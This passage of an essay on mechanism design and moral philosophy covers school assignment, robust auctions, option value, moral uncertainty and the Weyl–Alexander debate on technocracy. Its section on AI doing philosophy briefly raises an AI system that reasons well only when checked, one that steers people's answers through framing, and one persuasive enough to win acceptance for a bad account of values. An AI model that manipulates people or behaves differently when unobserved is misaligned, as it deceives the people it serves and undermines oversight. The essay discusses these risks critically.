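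The evidence about how well current models do philosophy is mostly personal impressions. Adelstein thinks their answers are worse than those of doctoral students but better than those of most undergraduates. Robert Wiblin's February 2026 interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill covers "how absurdly useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy". These opinions are some evidence, but a professional who finds a model useful can also discard its bad arguments, which a city official might not be able to spot.

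### Right answers, or answers people would endorse?

Adelstein looks for convergence in both of his plans, on the grounds that very different systems are unlikely to agree by accident. But he also expects AI systems to pick up human intuitions from the text they learn from. If they all learn from much the same text, they may agree because of that text, just as philosophers may agree because they have read the same books.

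Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, raises a more basic doubt in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He sees much of philosophy as extending concepts to cases that people did not have in mind when they formed them. If people ask whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments, for example, their existing moral practices may be compatible with several answers, none of them objectively correct. They might still care which answer an AI system reached, because after reflection they would endorse only some ways of extending those practices. Teaching a system to reason like that might be more like bringing it up in a particular culture than like teaching it physics.

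If Carlsmith is right, a dozen superintelligent systems could agree with one another and still be wrong by the only standard that people care about. Adelstein is less worried. In the podcast he leans towards telling AI to do what is objectively good instead of what humans would want on reflection, and he expects the two to converge in the end. That expectation is reasonable if there are moral facts that any good reasoner can discover. But moral realists don't have to believe this, because a moral claim can be true even if some intelligent beings can't discover it.

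Carlsmith thinks that sufficiently advanced AI will probably be able to reason as people would want by default. He worries more about whether it will do so when nobody can check. But he denies that people must solve all of philosophy now, or even know how they will eventually solve it. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time, usually without disaster. These mistakes threaten the whole future only if they set it permanently on the wrong path.

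It therefore matters whether people could reverse a decision. Adelstein believes that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future, and he and Moorhouse discuss whether humans should keep the power to undo the handover. They also discuss elected AI representatives, and an argument that democratic principles might favour a handover if digital minds deserved political rights and vastly outnumbered humans. That argument needs a rule for counting voters, because a million copies of one program could count as a million citizens or as one. A vote can't settle which, since the rule has to be in place before the votes are counted.

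### What a designer could use now

A designer can use AI for many philosophical tasks in mechanism design without trusting its judgement, because people can check the results. One such task is finding conflicts between aims. Suppose a city has two schools, one in the north and one in the south, with 100 places each. Of the 100 pupils in the north, 20 are poor, and of the 100 in the south, 80 are. Every family prefers its nearer school. The city has promised that every family can have a place at its nearer school if they want it, and that 40 to 60 per cent of the pupils at each school will be poor.

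A model could point out that the city can't keep both promises. At least 20 poor pupils from the south would have to attend the northern school, and 20 better-off pupils would have to move south to make room, so at least 40 of the 200 pupils would go to the school they like less. An official can confirm this by hand. If there were dozens of schools and a long list of promises, she would be unlikely to find the conflict herself, but she could still check an example a model found.

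Models can also help with proofs. Greenberg and colleagues proved that only one rule satisfies their five axioms for the US Army. A designer could ask a model which other rules become possible if the Army drops one of the axioms, and check the answer in Lean. The check would not show that the axioms were right for an army, or that the formal version of "no priority reversal" matched what the officers meant by it.

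Drafting definitions is less reliable but may be more valuable. Li wanted formal definitions of neglected properties such as protection from exploitation. A model could propose twenty, with cases where they give different results, and a policymaker could reject most of them in an afternoon. The model could also search existing definitions for unacceptable consequences. The score for a society's collective freedom ranked a coin toss between a murderer and his victim above a law against murder, and a search for harmful goals would probably have found that example quickly.

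Letting the model also choose among the drafts would be a mistake. The city still has to decide how many children may travel further to make the schools less divided, and a recommendation's fluency gives it no reason to accept an answer beyond the arguments the recommendation contains. Even a model that offers no recommendation can influence the result. Carlsmith describes an AI system that can predict how people's answers will change with the way it explains a question. The system may have no neutral way to ask. A city could reduce the danger by having several models, and some of the people who stand to lose, draft the options separately. That would work better against accidental bias than against a bias all the models share.

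Agreement would not reliably show that the problem had been solved. Wei Dai hopes for an account of how to reason about values that is convincing enough for everyone to eventually accept. But a sufficiently persuasive AI system could also get everyone to accept a bad account. Dai suspects that people may have to solve metaphilosophy before they can defend themselves against such persuasion, in which case they could not safely rely on the system's help to solve it.

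## Can institutions be designed well without answering these questions?

A city has to assign school places every year, so it can't wait for philosophers to answer these questions, and it can't take its principles from a model either. Its officials could try to make the unanswered questions matter less by assuming less about the people taking part, keeping options open in case values change, agreeing on a procedure instead of a goal, or hedging between rival moral theories. All four approaches help, but each relies on a moral judgement of its own, usually a smaller one than it avoids.

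### Assuming less about the participants

In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson complained that game theory treats too much as common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. His example was one person's estimate of how likely another is to have certain preferences. He thought the theory would become realistic only as economists weakened such assumptions.

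Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, give an example of why this matters. In the late 1970s, Myerson had a $100 budget for computer time and used it to work out the most profitable auction in three small cases, at 25 cents each. In the two cases where the buyers' values were correlated, the seller earned as much as if she had known what the object was worth to each buyer. In the third case, where the values were independent, she earned less.

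Correlation helps the seller because she can make the buyers bet on each other's reports. Suppose two buyers each value an object at 100 or 200 with equal probability, and their values match 80 per cent of the time. The seller gives the object to whoever reports the higher value, tosses a coin if the reports are equal, and charges the winner the amount he reported. A buyer who values the object at 200 is tempted to report 100, because he would then win one time in ten, when the other buyer's value is 100 and the coin favours him, for an expected gain of 10.

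To stop this, the seller requires anyone who reports 100 to accept a bet that pays him 5 if the other buyer also reports 100 and costs him 20 if the other reports 200. An honest buyer breaks even on the bet, because 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. A lying buyer expects to lose 15, because 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 20 = −15, which is more than the 10 he gains by lying. Both buyers therefore report honestly, and the seller earns 160 on average, compared with 140 in a second-price auction.

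The extra 20 depends on the figure of 80 per cent. If the values match only 60 per cent of the time, and the buyers know this, an honest buyer with a value of 100 expects to lose 5 and would do better not to take part. A buyer with a value of 200 expects to gain 10 by lying. In the second-price auction, bidding honestly remains a buyer's best strategy whatever the buyers believe about each other.

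*Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris 2005) responds to Wilson's complaint by allowing participants to hold a much wider range of beliefs about one another. It compares two demands on a mechanism. The first is that honesty should be an equilibrium whatever the participants believe. The second, which looks stricter, is that nobody should regret having been honest after learning everyone else's type, as long as the others were honest too. The paper shows that the two demands are equivalent if the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of types, or if preferences are quasilinear and the designer can set payments freely. The equivalence can fail when the payments have to balance.

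Robustness can cost the group money, as the neighbours' park shows. Under the pivotal rule, honesty is best whatever the neighbours believe, but the first neighbour's charge of 25 has to leave the group. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments would always keep the money among the neighbours, but the designer can count on honesty being an equilibrium only if the neighbours' beliefs about one another match the designer's assumptions.

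Brooks and Du survey a more recent approach, which looks for the mechanism with the highest guarantee. They define a mechanism's guarantee as the lowest payoff it could give the designer, whatever the participants know and whichever equilibrium they play. They acknowledge that this test has weaknesses. For example, if one mechanism always yields 1, and another yields 2 except in one far-fetched case, where it yields 0, the test selects the first.

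One of their examples shows how much this caution can lose. Two people could share the $1 cost of a public good that is almost certainly worth 90 cents to each of them but has a tiny chance of being worth nothing. If they split the cost, they will probably be 80 cents better off together. But suppose the mechanism must let each person safely refuse to pay, whatever the other does. Neither would pay the whole dollar alone, so there is always an equilibrium in which both refuse, and the guaranteed gain is zero. A mechanism fitted to what the two people know could achieve nearly all of the 80 cents.

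The test can also produce strange results for governments, which can compel people to take part. In the worst case, citizens know nothing about how a policy would affect them, so the government can do no better than choose whatever looked best before it consulted anyone. Brooks and Du suggest that designers rule out such cases by assuming people know at least a certain amount.

More fundamentally, a designer who wants a robust mechanism must still choose a goal, because the worst case depends on a standard, such as the seller's revenue. Two planners could both assume nothing about people's beliefs and still choose different mechanisms if one wants to maximise the sum of utilities and the other follows leximin.

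### Keeping options open

People can also be unsure what they themselves will want. In 1979 the economist David Kreps analysed how someone chooses a menu today when she will pick an item from it later, once she knows her tastes. She may sensibly pay more for a restaurant with a longer menu, even if she has a favourite dish now.

The same reasoning applies to public decisions. Suppose a resident wants her town to preserve a field, but thinks there is a probability *p* that she will later want houses on it. If the town commits to preserving the field and she changes her mind, she loses *γ*. If it commits to building and she does not change her mind, she loses *δ*. Keeping both possibilities open costs her *k* in any case, perhaps in delays and repeated reviews. Her expected losses are therefore *pγ*, (1 − *p*)*δ* and *k*, and she should prefer to keep both options when *pγ* > *k* and (1 − *p*)*δ*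 > *k*. With *γ* = *δ* = 10 and *k* = 2, the losses are:

| Chance that she changes her mind | Commit to preserving | Commit to building | Keep both open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

At a probability of 0.3 she should keep both options open, and at 0.1 she should commit to preserving the field. A neighbour who wants houses now, but thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he will come to prefer the field, has the same reason to keep both options open. They can therefore agree on a rule that does so, even though they currently want different things for the field.

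Political philosophers in the social contract tradition have long hoped that uncertainty could lead people to agree. James Buchanan suggested that people would accept fair general rules if they did not know their future position in society. But people soon form a good idea of their position. Uncertainty about values may last longer, since someone who knows exactly how rich she is may still become a parent, change her religion or discover a vocation.

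In the housing dispute, a town could allow denser building in selected areas for a fixed period and renew the permission only if published measures of affordability and infrastructure were satisfactory. Any houses already built would stay, but the permission to build more could lapse. Residents' priorities may also change, since someone who wants to protect the area may later need an affordable home for her children, and someone who wants growth may come to value quiet streets.

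A similar rule could cover options that nobody has thought of yet. Residents can agree in advance on how to try out a new proposal and withdraw it, even though they don't know what the proposal will be. If a resident thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new idea will be worth 50 to her, she should accept any trial that would itself make her worse off by less than 5. If every resident can expect to gain from a small enough trial, they can all accept some experimentation, though they may still disagree about how much.

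The town cannot keep every conceivable future open, so the argument needs a limit on which futures count. One proposal is to count a future only if the person could recognise it as hers under values she already holds and has a feasible way to reach it. Someone who values service, for example, can recognise a medical career as a life she might want. But if she is too old to finish the training, that future counts only if the town could offer a shorter course at a cost other people would accept.

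This limit keeps the argument within self-interest, but it also means the argument supports preserving bad options along with good ones. A resident who values living in an exclusive neighbourhood can easily recognise a future in which she wants to keep poorer families out. By this test, she has a reason to preserve the town's power to exclude them. The town would need a moral objection to exclusion to justify removing that power, and her uncertainty about her own tastes does not provide one.

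Waiting also harms some people more than others. A family without a home loses more from another year of reviews than a family that has one. People who are certain of their views can exploit those who are not by refusing every compromise until the more flexible side gives way. Rules that bind everyone to the same reviews would reduce that advantage, but uncertainty about values does not make bargaining power more equal.

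### Choosing a procedure instead of a goal

Some people take this reasoning further and argue that designers should not choose a social goal at all. Past thinkers wanted society to maximise the salvation of souls, progress towards a workers' paradise or total happiness, and on this view each goal suited the preferences of the people who proposed it. They conclude that a durable institution should not depend on any such goal being right, and that designers should instead choose a procedure that takes its aims from the population.

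The historical claim is too sweeping. Jeremy Bentham, for example, thought the suffering of animals mattered as well as that of people, and he gained nothing from that view. But whoever writes down society's goal does have an opportunity to favour themselves, and a designer can reasonably want to limit that opportunity.

A designer still needs some way to compare procedures. Ideally, the designer would measure regret, meaning how far a procedure's results fall short of what people turn out to want decades later. Nobody can measure that in advance, so the designer needs a substitute. Machine-learning engineers often face the same problem and use a surrogate loss, a quantity that is easier to minimise than the one they care about. They then have to ask how closely the two quantities are related, and whether that relationship holds when a system optimises the surrogate very strongly.

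Suppose the best possible result is worth 10, whatever people turn out to want. A constitution built around one way of life achieves 10 if people want that life and 2 if they do not. A looser constitution achieves 7 in either case. If *w* is the probability that people will want that life, the expected regret, or shortfall from 10, is 8(1 − *w*) for the first constitution and 3 for the second, so the first is better only if *w* is above 5/8. On this view, philosophers since Hobbes have argued too much about what people typically want rather than how widely their wants might vary.

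The next step is the claim that the less certain designers are about an option, the greater the loss from forbidding it, so they should forbid only what they are confident is bad. This would help explain why constitutions contain so many prohibitions and so few instructions about how to live. The designer's goal then becomes people's capacity to achieve whatever they turn out to want, which brings back all the difficulties of measuring agency. The rest of the case depends on the claim about forbidding options, but a proponent of the argument warns that this claim is an unverified conjecture, drafted with heavy help from a language model.

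The claim seems right only where people can reverse a mistake. Suppose a new practice is equally likely to turn out to be worth 5 or −5. If people can drop it as soon as it proves harmful, permitting it is worth 2.5 on average. If the stakes rise to 20 and −20, permitting it is worth 10, so greater uncertainty strengthens the case for permission. But if people cannot drop the practice, permitting it is worth nothing on average in either case, and if the two possible values are 20 and −40, permitting it is worth −10. Uncertainty about an irreversible practice can therefore be a good reason to forbid it.

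A procedure also embodies values. In a town of 100 taxpayers, 51 could vote to make the other 49 pay all the taxes. Majority voting permits this even though it counts everybody equally. Requiring unanimity would prevent it, but would also let anyone who profits from an unjust arrangement block its reform. A list of rights could protect the 49, but someone would have to decide which rights to include, and that is the kind of decision about right and wrong that relying on a procedure was supposed to avoid.

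Regret is a doubtful standard because institutions influence what people want. A family that has learnt not to want a place at a good school would report no regret about missing one. By this measure, a constitution that led its citizens to expect very little could count as a complete success. A designer would also have to combine different people's regrets, which requires a view about how much each person's regret should count.

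### Hedging between moral theories

A planner who cannot decide between two moral theories could give some weight to both. Philosophers use the term choiceworthiness for how strongly a theory favours an option. The expected choiceworthiness of an option *a* is

*EC*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*T*) *C*_T(*a*),

where *P*(*T*) is the planner's probability that theory *T* is correct, and *C*_T(*a*) is the score that *T* gives to *a*. This is the expected utility formula with moral theories in place of states of the world.

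Consider again the choice between *x*, which gives two people utilities of 10 and 1, and *y*, which gives them 4 each. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she should maximise the sum of utilities and a 40 per cent chance that she should maximise the utility of the worst-off person (maximin).

| | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 11 | 8 |
| Maximin | 1 | 4 |
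| Expected choiceworthiness | 7 | 6.4 |
| Expected choiceworthiness if maximin's scores are doubled | 7.4 | 8 |

Doubling maximin's scores doesn't change what maximin recommends, but it changes the planner's decision from *x* to *y*. She needs to know how a unit on one theory's scale compares with a unit on the other's, and neither theory contains the answer. Her problem is much like comparing utilities between people, except that she has no shared human experience to guide her. Some theories only rank options, so they have no units to compare.

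She could rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on each. But adding a terrible option that nobody would choose could then change the scale and with it the decision. If she does not rescale them, a theory she hardly believes can determine the decision, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. For example, a theory with a probability of only 1 per cent that scores an option at −1,000,000 reduces that option's expected choiceworthiness by 10,000, far more than anything else in the example.

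Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a moral parliament as an alternative. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose one theory has 60 of the 100 delegates and another has 40. The larger group gains 9 points if it gets its way on taxes and 1 if it gets its way on schools, and the smaller group's values are the reverse. If a lottery weighted by the number of delegates settled each issue, the larger group could expect 6 points and the smaller group 4. If they instead agree that the larger group will decide taxes and the smaller group schools, each gets 9.

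Each side gains by its own standard, and we can see this without comparing the two theories' units. This advantage requires at least two issues. If the parliament only has to choose between *x* and *y*, the delegates have nothing to trade, and a simple vote gives the 60 everything they want. Bostrom suggested that delegates should bargain as if a lottery would decide, even though the option with the most votes would win. That gives the smaller group some influence over compromises, but there is no compromise between *x* and *y*.

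A moral parliament is also a mechanism, so it may reward dishonesty. If the larger group pretended to care strongly about schools, it might get a further concession in return for giving them up. A real assembly could not assume that its delegates were honest, as one person reasoning privately can.

A city faces another difficulty because its residents assign different probabilities to moral theories. A convinced utilitarian would give utilitarianism nearly every seat in the parliament, while many of her neighbours would give it none. Some procedure has to combine their views before the seats can be allocated. Hedging therefore helps an individual official who is unsure more than it helps a public whose members are each confident of different answers.

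### Weyl, Alexander and the role of experts

Most people living under such a mechanism would struggle to check the reasoning behind it. This troubles the economist Glen Weyl, who designs mechanisms himself. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), he criticises the view that governments should leave most policy to experts trained in formal methods of optimisation. He argues that every formal model leaves something out, and that designers tend to overlook what does not affect people like themselves.

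Weyl points out that experts communicate with one another by writing papers and arguing in seminars, because they know how much votes, prices and "likes" leave out, yet they expect the public to communicate through those signals. He gives school choice as an example, and shares Hitzig's concern that the formal account of justice used there shuts down debate about desegregation. He also worries that mechanism design may have done more harm than good overall, although he does not try to measure its benefits to people such as Boston's families.

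Weyl's remedy is to balance three aims. Optimality is how well a design performs in the model, fidelity is how closely the model matches the world, and legibility is how easily outsiders can understand and criticise the design. Weyl thinks experts neglect legibility, and that designers should accept some loss of performance to improve it. He doubts that anyone can define legibility formally, and notes that under one recent definition of an "obvious" mechanism, chess would be obvious and an ordinary conversation extremely complicated.

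Richer models of value face the same criticism. Years before the moral graph, Weyl warned that Joe Edelman's work on eliciting people's values could create a "priestly" class of designers who claimed to see into other people's souls. This worry is easier to understand in light of the interviews that turned participants' opinions into values cards, though participants could edit their own cards.

In January 2021 the blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* that some of Weyl's own examples did not fit his definition of technocracy. Robert Moses, who rebuilt much of New York, had no formal training in city planning, and Oscar Niemeyer did not test a trial village before he designed Brasilia. Alexander thought Weyl had merged several separate questions, including whether change should come from above, whether experts or the public should decide, and whether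 to rely on fixed rules or human judgement.

Alexander argued that formal rules are useful because they are rigid. An official who judges each case individually can favour his friends every time. Someone who wants to bias a short algorithm for drawing electoral districts can do so only crudely, and everyone can inspect the result. Consultation has biases too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, he wrote, public feedback on housing usually amounts to a demand to build nothing.

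Alexander also cited medical studies in which simple algorithms diagnosed psychosis better than doctors did, and were usually more accurate alone than when doctors could overrule them. He acknowledged that this might not carry over to decisions about society. It probably often won't, because answers to questions of justice can't be checked the way a diagnosis can be checked against a patient's later health.

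In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he had misunderstood some of Alexander's community, and denied being against mechanisms, since he was best known for designing them. He objected to people who call their own way of reasoning a "mechanism" to claim that it is uniquely unbiased, and then refuse to justify it in terms others accept. He also rejected Alexander's example of school desegregation as a success for experts, because communities had campaigned for it for decades.

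In the comments that followed on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander raised a difficulty for legibility. He had read Weyl's criticism of other economists' design for a sale of broadcasting frequencies fairly closely and still could not tell which side was right. He doubted that a public debate would produce the correct reserve price. His doubt is reasonable and suggests that outsiders can contribute more by questioning a design's aims than by checking its equations.

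Two readers with experience of drawing electoral districts gave the most useful evidence. One pointed out that even when an algorithm draws the districts, someone must decide whether to count children, non-citizens and prisoners, and whether to balance the parties or ethnic groups. The other said he had written redistricting software for the Florida Senate in 2012, after voters had amended the state constitution to require compact districts. He recalled that nobody thought "compact" had a precise meaning, but the rule still seriously obstructed politicians who wanted to draw the districts for their own advantage.

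These accounts support Alexander's claim that a formal rule can restrain people acting in bad faith, and Weyl's claim that no rule is free of value judgements. The two claims are compatible if the rule is public and the people who choose its inputs have to defend their choices. Neither claim depends on settling the foundations of ethics. But even when the rule is public, someone still has to decide whether prisoners count.

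### Agreement on rules without agreement on reasons

People often accept the same rule for different reasons. One parent may support deferred acceptance because no child loses a place to someone with lower priority, and another because she no longer has to guess what her neighbours will do. In his later work, Rawls hoped that people with very different outlooks could support the same political principles, each for their own reasons, an agreement he called an overlapping consensus. Gerald Gaus similarly argued that citizens can share a social morality if each has sufficient reasons of her own to accept its authority.

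If they are right, a society does not need its philosophers to agree on these questions. But there may be no rule that everybody has reason to accept, and Gaus conceded that public justification sometimes fails. What people accept also depends on their alternatives. A family that cannot afford a private school may put up with an admissions rule that a richer family would refuse, so its acceptance is weak evidence that the rule is fair.

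People also need some agreement on how to decide. If they disagree about the voting rule, they need another rule for choosing it, and they could disagree about that one too. In practice they usually stop when they reach an arrangement that most of them already accept, such as an elected council or a constitution. They do not have to prove that it is the best one, so an institution can take the place of much philosophical agreement.

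Procedures that most people accept cannot fully replace answers to these questions, as Boston's history shows. The city had elected officials and established procedures in 1974, when a federal court found that it had deliberately segregated its schools. Many residents fiercely resisted the court-ordered changes. If the only standard had been whether the city followed procedures that most residents accepted, the court would have had little reason to intervene. It relied instead on a constitutional principle that children are entitled to equal protection whatever their neighbours prefer.

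The court did not need a complete theory of justice to condemn deliberate segregation. Utilitarians, followers of Rawls and most other moral philosophers can all condemn it without agreeing on why it is wrong. They are much less likely to agree on how far children should have to travel to make schools less segregated, which the city also had to decide.
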